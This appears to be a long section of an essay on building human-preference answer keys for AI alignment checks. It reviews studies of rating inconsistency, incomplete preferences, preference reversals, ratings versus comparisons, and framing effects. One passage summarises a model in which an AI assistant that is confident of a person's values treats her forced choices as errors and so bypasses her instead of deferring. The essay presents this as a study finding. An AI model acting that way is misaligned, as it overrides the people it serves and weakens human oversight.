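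The 57% is less alarming for an alignment check than it sounds, because hardly anyone would include an item like "Hello" in an answer key. On value-laden content, which designers do care about, there were three constructed preferences and one unsettled one, which is too few to conclude much.

It is also unclear how many of the 44 cases are true repetitions. The whole PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so the ratings were probably minutes apart. After the opening turn, participants rated two replies from the same model together, so someone could have rated two identical replies on one screen. In other cases, the same text may have appeared in different conversations and could have suited one better than another. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a rating scale adds some noise to each person's ratings.

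#### Equivalent prompts

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs contained what the researchers considered the same request in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8% differed by no more than 15 points and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

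| Subject of the two prompts | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging a reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Ghafouri and colleagues treat all the large differences as signs of constructed preferences, but the first two rows look quite different from each other. The reactor wordings shifted the average by 15 points, so the wording probably had a systematic effect, unless people saw a real difference between the requests. With the app, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the changes cancelled out, which looks more like random error. To tell how much of that error the wording caused, the researchers would need people to rate an identical prompt twice, and PluriHarms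 has no such repeats.

They also ran their own survey of 15 people, and about 13% of them (about two people) gave equivalent prompts ratings at least 15 points apart.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

The most striking claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency differently here. They had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person and theme they then calculated

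inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew groups of five people, and took each group's majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

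The detailed results don't quite match the claim. Keeping only the more consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Keeping only the less consistent raters flipped 11, which may overlap with the 17. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, roughly matches the published figure of one in five. A designer would use only the first filter, which flipped about one prompt in nine.

A bigger problem is that nobody in this analysis answered the same question twice. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give quite different ratings within a theme. Someone who rates five prompts about weapons at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be drawing sensible distinctions and would perhaps give the same ratings next week. Yet that person gets a higher ratio, and so counts as less consistent,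 than someone who rates every prompt about weapons at 95.

The other main result is that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between a person's inconsistency ratio and their mean rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive verdicts. But raters who condemn whole themes could also explain this result, because they will tend to have both high ratings and low variance without being any more reliable than the others.

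The filter could be removing noise or people with other views. It does not seem to remove any particular demographic group. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, though personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predict the inconsistency ratio. Still, with a correlation of −0.65, the filter removes many more permissive raters than strict ones, whatever their demographics. To test whether this is justified, researchers could repeat identical prompts and check whether permissive raters contradict themselves more often. If they don't, the filter is excluding people for their opinions. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves the models that developers train on the ratings.

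### Inattention and better noise models

A simpler explanation for the inconsistency is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persists among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items, and that it varies with wording and content. This is a good argument against blaming a few lazy raters, but it is less convincing against brief lapses, which even careful people have and which are more likely to matter on a dull or difficult item.

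A more technical objection is that existing statistical models can already handle inconsistency. The Bradley-Terry model, for instance, can have a different noise level for each rater and item. The researchers accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, which developers can reasonably train on. But they reply that the four kinds of answer need different treatment, and that adding noise parameters does not separate an uninformative answer from one that is informative under a particular wording. They add that the errors they found lean in one direction, which a standard noise model handles badly.

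The first part of this seems right, although a model could include a separate class of people who guess, as Converse's did. No model can recover the distinction from a single answer per person, so the designer has to collect answers to repeated and reworded queries first. The second part is much weaker because it depends on the inconsistency ratio.

### When two options cannot be compared

Some people may give unstable answers even when nothing is missing or wrong in them or in the question, because their values are clear and stable but do not rank the two options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, but he did not find them equal either. Decision theorists say that such a person has *incomplete preferences*.

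The *small-improvement test* is the standard way to tell this apart from equality. Suppose someone prefers neither A nor B. The experimenter makes A slightly better, so that the person clearly prefers the new version, A+, to A. If A and B were equal, the person should now prefer A+ to B. If they still have no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were not equal. Sartre's student would presumably remain torn even if he could contribute slightly more to the war.

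The test can fail when people have trouble noticing small differences. Suppose a person notices only gaps larger than 1, and A, B and A+ are worth 0, 0.5 and 1.2 to them. They prefer A+ to A (a gap of 1.2) but cannot choose between A+ and B (a gap of 0.7), even though they rank everything on a single scale. A designer can avoid this failure by making the gap between A and A+ more than twice the smallest gap the person notices. If the person still cannot choose between A+ and B, a single scale with a fixed threshold does not explain the result.

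#### Why forced choice makes a rational person look inconsistent

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model such a person as having two utilities, say one for honesty and one for kindness. She always picks reply A over reply B if A is better on both, but she does not rank them if A is more honest and B is kinder. If a form requires her to choose anyway, she has to weigh honesty against kindness, and the weight she uses may vary a little from one occasion to the next.

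Let d1 be A's advantage in honesty and d2 its advantage in kindness, which is negative if B is kinder. With a weight *w* on honesty, she picks A when

w·d1 + (1 − w)·d2 > 0

If *w* varies around an average *t* with standard deviation τ, the chance that she picks A is approximately

P(A over B) ≈ Φ( (t·d1 + (1 − t)·d2) / (τ·|d1 − d2|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. Suppose d1 = 4, d2 = −3, t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. The top of the fraction is 0.5 and the bottom is 0.7, so she picks A about 76% of the time. Asked twice, she contradicts herself 36% of the time. Someone who sees only her choices, and assumes that she ranks everything on one scale, will conclude that she makes mistakes. In fact her two utilities have not changed at all.

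If both advantages are ten times larger, the fraction stays the same and she contradicts herself just as often. Enlarging a close pair reduces random slips but not this kind of instability, so when enlarging the pair doesn't make her more consistent, a designer can take that as a sign that the options are incomparable.

Benavoli and colleagues also show why the mistake could matter for safety. In their model, an AI assistant decides whether to act by itself or defer to a person. If the assistant is certain of the person's values and treats her choices as error-prone, deferring to her is never its best option. Forcing her to choose between incomparable options makes her choices look error-prone, which gives the assistant a reason to bypass her. They conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start".

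That conclusion is a bit strong. It holds only if the weight varies, since someone who always applied the same weight would answer consistently. It also assumes that incomparability is real. As Wang notes, a minority of philosophers think that one option in a hard choice is better, or that the options are equal, and the person doesn't know which. On that view, she is uncertain, and more thought or information could in principle settle her answer. But the practical point for the designer of an answer key holds either way, because a forced answer hides that she could not choose.

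### What "equal", "cannot compare" and "no opinion" should do

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and not penalising people who use it. One such option is better than none, but it lumps together people whose answers should affect the answer key in different ways:

| Answer | What it means | What it should do in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| "Equal" | The person values both options the same | Accept either choice from the agent, but expect it to switch if one option becomes noticeably better |
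| "Cannot compare" | Each option is better in some respect, and the person does not rank them | Accept either choice, even after a small improvement to one option |
| "No opinion" | The person has no judgment to report | Leave the answer out of the key, and record how often this happens |

In terms of the half-spaces from value alignment verification, "equal" puts the person's weights on the boundary. An agent that strongly prefers either option is then mistaken, so the answer can still be used to test agents. "Cannot compare" provides no boundary, because no single list of weights represents the person. But if A+ is both more honest and kinder than A, an agent that picks A over A+ is still mistaken, even if the person can't compare either of them with B.

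"No opinion" should not count as half a vote for each side. Suppose 40 people choose A, 20 choose B and 40 have no opinion. Among those with a view, A wins by 67% to 33%. Splitting the other 40 evenly changes this to 60% to 40%, which makes opinion look more divided than it is. The key should report both the 67% and the number of people who had a view, here 60 out of 100, because the percentage alone hides how many had none. If most people have no opinion, the query probably needs rewriting or needs people who know more about the subject.

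When these options are available, some people will pick "no opinion" to save effort, and others will not report a weak but real preference that a forced choice would have revealed. A reasonable compromise is to offer all three, ask anyone who picks one which way they lean, and record that answer separately. Many people will be unsure of the difference between "equal" and "cannot compare", so on the most important pairs, it is safer to improve one of the two items and ask again than to rely on the label they chose.

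The agent needs the same answer choices as the people. Wang points out that an AI agent built to maximise a single score will always rank two options or call them equal, so it cannot judge them incomparable. If people could answer "cannot compare" but the agent had to pick an option, its choice doesn't show whether it would have recognised that the two were hard to compare.

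## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and prices

Judges can say which of two options is better, score each option on a scale, or say what each is worth in money. The designer of an answer key has to pick a format, and people who answer consistently in one format can still contradict themselves in another. If procedure invariance held, meaning that people's preferences stayed the same however they were elicited, the choice of format would affect only cost and convenience.

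### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, 1990) gives an example with two bets. A *likely bet* pays $10 with a probability of 28/36, and a *long shot* pays $100 with a probability of 3/36. On average, the likely bet pays $7.78 and the long shot $8.33. Most people choose the likely bet. But when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most ask more for the long shot. This switch in preference between formats is called a preference reversal.

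Someone who really preferred the likely bet but put a higher price on the long shot would be easy to exploit. Suppose she owns the long shot and prices the likely bet at $7 and the long shot at $12. A trader could give her the likely bet in exchange for the long shot, buy the likely bet from her for $7, and sell the long shot back to her for $12. She would again own the long shot but have $5 less.

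Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the effect in 1971. Of their 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the likely bet in a pair. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the likely bet, was rare. Careless answers should produce both kinds about equally often, so carelessness did not seem to explain the result.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments. The abstract of their *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They went through a dozen or so possible explanations. One was that people had no reason to think hard about imaginary bets. Another was that the earlier experimenters had been psychologists, whom participants might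 suspect of tricking them. In one experiment, some participants had nothing riding on their answers, and others played out one of their decisions for real money. Leaving out a few ties, their answers were:

| Chose | Priced higher | Without incentives | With incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bet | Likely bet | 49 | 26 |
| Likely bet | Long shot | 71 | 69 |
| Long shot | Likely bet | 14 | 22 |
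| Long shot | Long shot | 113 | 145 |

Counting ties, people who chose the likely bet then priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without incentives and 70% with them. The opposite reversal followed only about one in ten choices of the long shot. Sceptics had tried and failed to eliminate the effect, and real money did not reduce it.

### Circular choices or mismatched prices

A reversal can arise either because a person's choices are circular or because her choices are consistent with each other but don't match her prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these possibilities by adding a third option, a sure sum of money X between her two prices.

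Take someone who chooses the likely bet but prices it at $7 and the long shot at $15, and let X be $9. If her prices are right, she should take the long shot over $9, and $9 over the likely bet. Her actual choices show what went wrong:

| $9 or the long shot? | $9 or the likely bet? | Diagnosis | Share of standard reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $9 | Her choices are circular | 10.0% |
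| $9 | $9 | She overprices the long shot | 65.5% |
| Long shot | Likely bet | She underprices the likely bet | 6.1% |
| $9 | Likely bet | She does both | 18.4% |

The standard reversal occurred in 45% of cases and the opposite reversal in 4%. Overpricing of the long shot contributed to about 84% of the standard reversals, and circular choices explained a tenth of them.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman explain the overpricing by *scale compatibility*, the tendency to give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so the $100 prize counts for more when people set a price than when they choose. They found a similar pattern with risk-free delayed payments, where people chose a smaller sum that came sooner but put a higher price on a larger one that came later. Lichtenstein and Slovic offer a related explanation, that people who set a price start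 from the top prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough.

*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes weaknesses in this diagnosis before reporting a new test. In the 1990 experiment, only the order of a person's two prices affected what she was paid. Someone who valued the bets at $5 and $6 lost nothing by writing $50 and $60, so calling a price too high is risky. The experimenters also fixed the sure sums in advance, so they could have missed people whose choices were circular only for other sums.

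Random error can also make choices look circular. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine someone who likes both bets equally but is less consistent about the long shot. When the alternative is a fairly generous sure sum, she takes the long shot 27% of the time and the likely bet 7% of the time. The probability that her choices form the circle that matches a standard reversal is then 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or 12.6%, while the probability of the opposite circle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or 2.6%. Such noise could explain some or all of the 10% that the diagnosis attributes to circular choices.

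To get around these problems, they asked people the same questions many times. In their second experiment, 184 people repeatedly chose between a bet and sure sums from £4 to £11. The likely bet was an 80% chance of £12, and the long shot was a 25% chance of £50. A bet's value to someone is then the sum at which she would take the bet half the time. The same people also stated each bet's value on a slider, under a payment rule designed to reward honest answers.

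| How the researchers obtained the values | Mean value, likely bet | Mean value, long shot | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices | £8.18 | £6.55 | 12 people | 1 person |
| Stated directly | £8.87 | £18.32 | 117 people | 1 person |

Nearly two thirds of people reverse their preference when they state values, but the reversal almost disappears when both answers come from choices. In some extreme cases, 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the likely bet could pay, yet chose the likely bet all eight times they saw the pair. These results support the main finding of 1990, that people overprice the long shot, but not the smaller finding that they underprice the likely bet, because they slightly overpriced that too.

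People who stated a high value for one long shot also tended to state a high value for a slightly different one (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings). But the correlation between a person's stated value for a long shot and the value inferred from their choices about the same bet was only 0.17. So a designer could find that the stated values are highly reliable without learning whether they predict choices.

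Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which format reveals the "true" preference. They use choices as the baseline because most decision theories do. Designers of answer keys often have more reason to favor one format, because they know what the key is for. If an agent will choose between actions on people's behalf, people's own choices are probably more relevant than the prices they would name.

### Markets, incentives and noise

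Some economists have replied that reversals arise in an artificial situation, where people answer once, alone and without feedback. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid for bets in a second-price auction, where the winner trades at the runner-up's bid and the best strategy is to bid one's true value. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds, bids generally agreed with choices, and neither kind of reversal was more common than the other.

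One reading is that people have stable preferences but need practice to express them. The other is that bidders drift towards the market prices they see, which would make the later bids weaker evidence of each person's own view. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the later bids, since people who priced bets individually started out much like the bidders but gave different results by the fifth round. Either way, people who judge AI outputs usually see each item once and get no market feedback, so they resemble the first-round bidders.

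Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) offer a different reply in *Preference Reversals*, based on a reanalysis of earlier experiments. They accept that incentives hardly changed the overall number of reversals, but argue that incentives did change the pattern. When payment rewarded truthful answers, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the data as well as any model could.

A simple version of such a model shows how this is possible. Let *q* be the share of people who really prefer the likely bet, *r* the chance that someone chooses the wrong bet by mistake, and *s* the chance that her prices come out in the wrong order. Then

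standard reversals = q(1 − r)s + (1 − q)r(1 − s)

opposite reversals = qr(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − r)s

and the difference between them is (2q − 1)(s − r). Random errors can therefore produce lopsided reversals, as long as most people prefer the same bet and one format is noisier than the other.

Grether and Plott's unpaid answers do not fit this model. The choices split almost evenly, 120 to 127, which under the model means that either preferences are evenly split or people choose almost at random. If preferences were evenly split, prices would split evenly too, but 184 of the 247 answers priced the long shot higher. If choices were almost random, they would agree with prices about half the time, but they agreed 66% of the time.

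The paid answers fit exactly, with *q* = 12%, *r* = 32% and *s* = 8%. On this account, 88% of people really preferred the long shot, and their prices were mostly right but their choices were often mistaken. This is the opposite of the 1990 diagnosis, which treated choices as the standard and prices as the source of error.

Repeated choices can distinguish the two accounts, and they support the 1990 one. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, 127 of the 184 people chose the likely bet all eight times. Someone who preferred the long shot and chose wrongly 32% of the time would do that about once in 10,000 attempts. If each format reveals a person's true preference more than half the time, two formats can disagree at most half the time, but here they disagreed for 118 of the 184 people (64%). The bets differed from those of 1979, so this doesn't refute the reanalysis, but it shows that truth-revealing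 incentives don't remove the problem in general.

The effect attributed to payment may instead come from playing the gambles out. A follow-up by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2012), *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, compared hypothetical gambles, gambles played out for no money, and gambles played for money, and reports that playing the gambles out has an effect of its own.

#### Changing the unit of the answer

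Pavlo Blavatskyy developed a more detailed noise model, in which a stated price is a random draw from the range of values that a person finds plausible. The chance of a reversal is the chance that she chooses A multiplied by the chance that she prices B higher. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, fitted this model to 90 decisions from each of 60 people. When people answered in dollars, 45% of cases were standard reversals and 2.7% were opposite ones. The fitted model predicted about 20% of each, so noise alone does not explain why standard reversals were so much more common.

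Collins and James then had people answer in probabilities instead of prices. People received a sum of cash and said what probability of winning a prize would make them willing to swap. Total reversals fell from 48% to 27%, close to the 33% that the noise model predicted. Collins and James conclude that the unit of the answer causes the excess reversals when people name prices, and that noise causes the rest.

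Answers in the probability task agreed better with people's choices than answers in the pricing task did, but they weren't more rational. People contradicted themselves more often within the probability task, for example by ranking a bet above another that was better in every respect. So when two formats agree, this might only mean that they share the same flaws.

### Ratings and comparisons of AI replies

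Researchers usually collect comparisons or ratings of chatbot replies, and rarely prices. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested comparisons against ratings on 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. For comparisons, people said which reply was better or called the two equal. For ratings, they scored each reply separately from 1 to 7, and the researchers treated the reply with the higher score as the winner.

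The researchers report that the two formats disagreed on about 59% of pairs. This sounds even worse than the results with gambles, but their detailed results show that most of the disagreements were ties:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Only the last row contains strict reversals. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in 34% of those. If the formats were unrelated, the winners would differ in about half, so 34% is still a lot of disagreement.

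Many of the ties probably come from the rating scale. About 80% of replies scored above 4, and people often gave the top score of 7, which leaves little room to separate two good replies. Pooling scores can add more ties. Each reference rating was the average of three people's scores, rounded to a whole number, so averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both became 5.

#### Different people gave the two answers

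With the gambles, the same person chose one bet but priced the other higher. With the replies, 13 people gave ratings and 13 others made comparisons. The verdict on each item pooled three answers. The disagreement between ratings and comparisons could therefore come from the format, differences between the two groups, or random error.

Agreement between people using the comparison format provides a rough benchmark. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's answers against the pooled answers of the other three and found 62.7% agreement. They counted a tie on one side as half an agreement, which they did not do when comparing formats. Scored the same way, the two formats agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% full agreement plus half of the 45.0% with a tie on one side). Changing both the format and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing only the person.

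Format may still make a difference despite the match. Both sides of the format comparison used pooled answers, which should be less noisy than a single person's, so agreement should be somewhat higher than 62.7% if format had no effect, though it is unclear how much higher. The inconsistent pairs also had smaller gaps in their ratings, as one would expect if random error on close pairs caused much of the inconsistency.

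OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo provides better evidence of a format effect. It judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, so differences between people cannot explain its inconsistencies. Among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 38%. But a language model from 2023 may be sensitive to format in ways that people are not.

The researchers also tried a hybrid, in which people saw both replies together and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings put the replies in a different order from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, although the scale was the same. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two replies side by side. This is plausible, since in one case the people who compared the replies found one dull and preferred the denser one, while those who rated them gave the dense reply a low score for ignoring the instructions. But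 the 58% is hard to interpret without a second group of people rating the replies separately, because they might also have disagreed with the first group on a large share of pairs.

A cleaner experiment would have each person judge the same pairs twice, some days apart. The second time, half the pairs would appear in the same format and half in the other. If 30% of verdicts changed when the format stayed the same and 40% changed when it switched, the switch would account for the extra 10 points. The human data from Bansal and colleagues does not provide this figure.

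### When the format decides which model wins

The format of an answer key can also change the verdict on an agent. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each of 553 new instructions. People judged those picks against replies from a stronger OpenAI model, again in both formats. Choosing an Alpaca reply at random won 33.9% of the human comparisons, and the reward models improved on that baseline as follows:

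| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared replies | Gain when people rated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons looked more than twice as good as training on ratings when people compared replies, but the advantage vanished when they rated replies. The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. The evidence mainly supports this for comparisons, where the comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points, a more substantial lead though not an overwhelming one. When people rated replies, the ratings-trained model led by only 0.7 points, and with 553 instructions each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The pattern was similar when GPT-3.5 was the judge.

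This is a problem for alignment checks because developers often train models on comparisons. Such a model may have learned whatever sways people in a side-by-side view, including things they would not value on reflection. If the answer key were also made of comparisons, the model would earn credit for those same things. Collecting at least part of the key in another format is an easy way to look for this problem.

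More recent studies suggest what those things might be, though most concern AI judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that comparisons amplify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style, while separate scores can miss subtle differences that do matter. If two replies are equally accurate and one is a bit friendlier, a judge who has to compare them has little besides friendliness to base the choice on.

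In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models revised replies that users had found fault with, either with or without seeing the user's feedback. The revisions made without the feedback fixed the targeted problem less often, but in most settings an AI judge still preferred them to the revisions made with it. "Which reply is better?" and "Did the reply fix the problem?" therefore led to opposite verdicts on the same replies. Human judges might do better, particularly the users who raised the problems, but a designer who wants to know whether a reply fixed the problem should ask that directly.

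### How many answers each format needs

Comparisons also have a theoretical advantage for ranking items. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study an idealised case in which everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes. People give only yes-or-no ratings, and each person has their own threshold for saying yes, which nobody knows in advance.

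A person's ratings reveal the order of two items only if their threshold falls between the two. Suppose 100 items have quality scores scattered at random between 0 and 1. The closest two are typically about 0.0001 apart, so only about one person in 10,000 has a threshold in that gap. Villemaud and colleagues prove that an almost perfect ranking of *n* items needs on the order of n² people, which is 10,000 for 100 items. A perfect ranking needs an infinite number on average, because gaps can be arbitrarily small. Sorting with comparisons takes on the order of n log n questions, or roughly 660 for 100 items.

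The real advantage of comparisons is almost certainly smaller. The theory assumes that comparisons are free of error, but people are close to guessing on the same close pairs that take so many ratings to separate, so a designer would have to repeat the comparisons many times. A 7-point scale also carries more information than a yes or no, since it gives each person six thresholds instead of one. And few alignment checks need a perfect ranking. If only one person in 10,000 would accept one reply and reject the other, it hardly matters which of them the agent prefers.

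Differences in strictness make ratings less informative when each person rates only a few items. If a strict person gives reply A a 4 and a lenient one gives reply B a 6, the scores are weak evidence about which reply is better. Having the same person rate both replies removes most of this problem.

### Choices and written instructions

People can also describe what they want in words, as most users do when they direct an AI agent. A written description can in principle cover cases that no finite list of choices would. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether descriptions work better than choices in practice in *Should I State or Should I Show?*.

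In one study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They could look at their earlier choices while writing, and good instructions could earn them money. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, tried to predict these new choices from either the old choices or the written instructions.

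| What the model received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those 13 choices | 73% |

The three-point gap between choices and instructions is large relative to their gains over the 65% baseline, which were nine points for choices and six for instructions. The last row suggests that written descriptions can work well. One written by Claude did about as well as the choices themselves, so people's own descriptions must have left out useful information. People tended to write about the "highest" payment or the "chance" of winning, whereas Claude used the term "expected value" much more often and wrote descriptions over six times as long.

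Two informative choices were enough to match the instructions. These could be hard choices between lotteries close in value, or choices designed to reveal well-known departures from standard decision theory. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was clearly better, raised accuracy only to 68%. Almost everyone answers easy choices the same way, so they provide little information about the individual.

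This complicates the advice to avoid close pairs. Lopsided pairs are good for catching an agent that is badly wrong, but much less useful for finding out how people differ. A designer who wants to know a particular person's values has to include some close pairs and accept noisier judgments.

People were bad at telling which method worked better for them. Choices did better for 46%, instructions did better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Among people for whom one method did better, 56% picked it when they had to select a method for their own agent, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Letting judges use the format they find most natural therefore does not guarantee better answers.

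The comparison is a little unfair to instructions, because the test consisted of more choices between similar lotteries. Any quirk in how people answer that format would have helped an agent that had already seen a person's choices. The study shows that choices predict further choices better than instructions do, but not that they better reflect what people would want after thinking about it. Lotteries are also much simpler than questions about how an AI agent should behave. An instruction can state that an agent must never read private messages, a rule that two choices could not convey.

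If an agent receives both choices and instructions, which one it follows depends partly on the model. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49% of the time. A check that gives the agent both should record how they conflict, because the agent may follow one while the answer key is based on the other.

### Matching the format to the purpose

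Comparisons are usually the best way to put options in order. They avoid differences in how strictly raters score, they can separate two good replies that would both score 7, and they resemble the choices an agent has to make. Their main weakness is that superficial differences can sway raters. Asking about a specific quality helps, so if accuracy is what matters, "Which reply is more accurate?" is safer than "Which reply is better?"

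Measuring how much better one option is takes more work. A single comparison shows only which option the judge prefers. With many comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model can estimate the size of the difference, but only relative to the noise in the judges' choices. Ratings give a size directly, but a step from 3 to 4 may mean a much larger difference to one person than to another. Prices have a meaningful unit, but the experiments with gambles suggest that people will overweight anything the option offers in that unit. For instance, a question about fair compensation for an agent's mistake would probably draw attention to the financial losses and away from the distress.

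The repeated choices that Loomes and Pogrebna used avoid this problem. In their first experiment, people chose between a bet and each whole sum from £4 to £12, four times each. The researchers estimated the bet's value to each person as £3.50 plus 25p for every time the person chose it, so choosing it 16 times out of 36 gave a value of £7.50. This produces an amount in pounds without asking anyone to name one. A similar method could work for AI outputs. People could choose between a basic reply now and a better one after 10 seconds, a minute or five minutes, and the point at which they switch would show how much waiting time the improvement is worth to them. This takes many questions, so it only makes sense for the few trade-offs on which the verdict depends.

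To find out whether an option is acceptable, designers should ask directly, "Would it be acceptable for the agent to do this?" They should avoid comparisons, because the better of two dangerous options is still dangerous. People will differ in how strict they are, but that difference is part of what the designer wants to know. The share of people who would accept each action, such as 90 out of 100 for one and 55 for another, is more useful than an average score. An average of 5 out of 7 could mean that everyone finds the action fairly good or that a third of them find it intolerable.

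A designer who needs both a threshold and a ranking can first ask whether each option is acceptable, then have people compare only the ones that pass. The agent should be given the same two steps, because it can't reject both options if it is only asked to pick the better one.

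## Wording and presenting the question

After the designer has settled on a format, the wording of a question can still reverse the answer. The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths:

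| Wording | Certain option | Risky option | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die, so both rows describe the same options. The difference in answers is a *framing effect*, a change caused by a question's wording and not its substance. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have given a different answer to the other version.

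Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to the starting point from which people count. The word "saved" prompts people to count up from everyone dying, and "die" prompts them to count down from everyone living. In both directions, each additional life matters a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that *x* lives feel like √x. Saving 200 people for certain then feels like a gain of 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 feels like a gain of only 8.2, so the certain option wins. In the "die" version, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of 16.3, so the gamble wins.

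The effect is real but probably smaller than it first looked. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect was about half its original size (0.60 standard deviations, down from 1.13), or a gap of roughly 29 percentage points instead of 50. It was statistically significant in 86% of the samples. Its size was about the same online and in the laboratory, and in the United States and other countries.

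### Wording that adds information

A framing effect shows inconsistency only if the two wordings mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel argued that in the disease problem they don't, because people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so switching is sensible. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap between the versions shrank from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people per group the drop could easily have been chance. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per group for the blog Data Colada and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly".

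Another objection is that the certain option states only half of its outcome. "200 people will be saved" omits the 400 who die, while the risky option covers both possibilities. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) note that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which outcomes the descriptions mention. However, in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave 477 people full descriptions of both options and still found a framing effect. Completing the descriptions is therefore worthwhile, but the wording can still affect people's answers.

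Other changes of wording clearly add information. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy using survival data. Surgery became more attractive when the data gave the probability of living instead of dying, which is a framing effect. It also became more attractive when the researchers named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified. The effect of naming them doesn't show whether people's judgments are consistent, because people know things about surgery and radiation that were not in the data.

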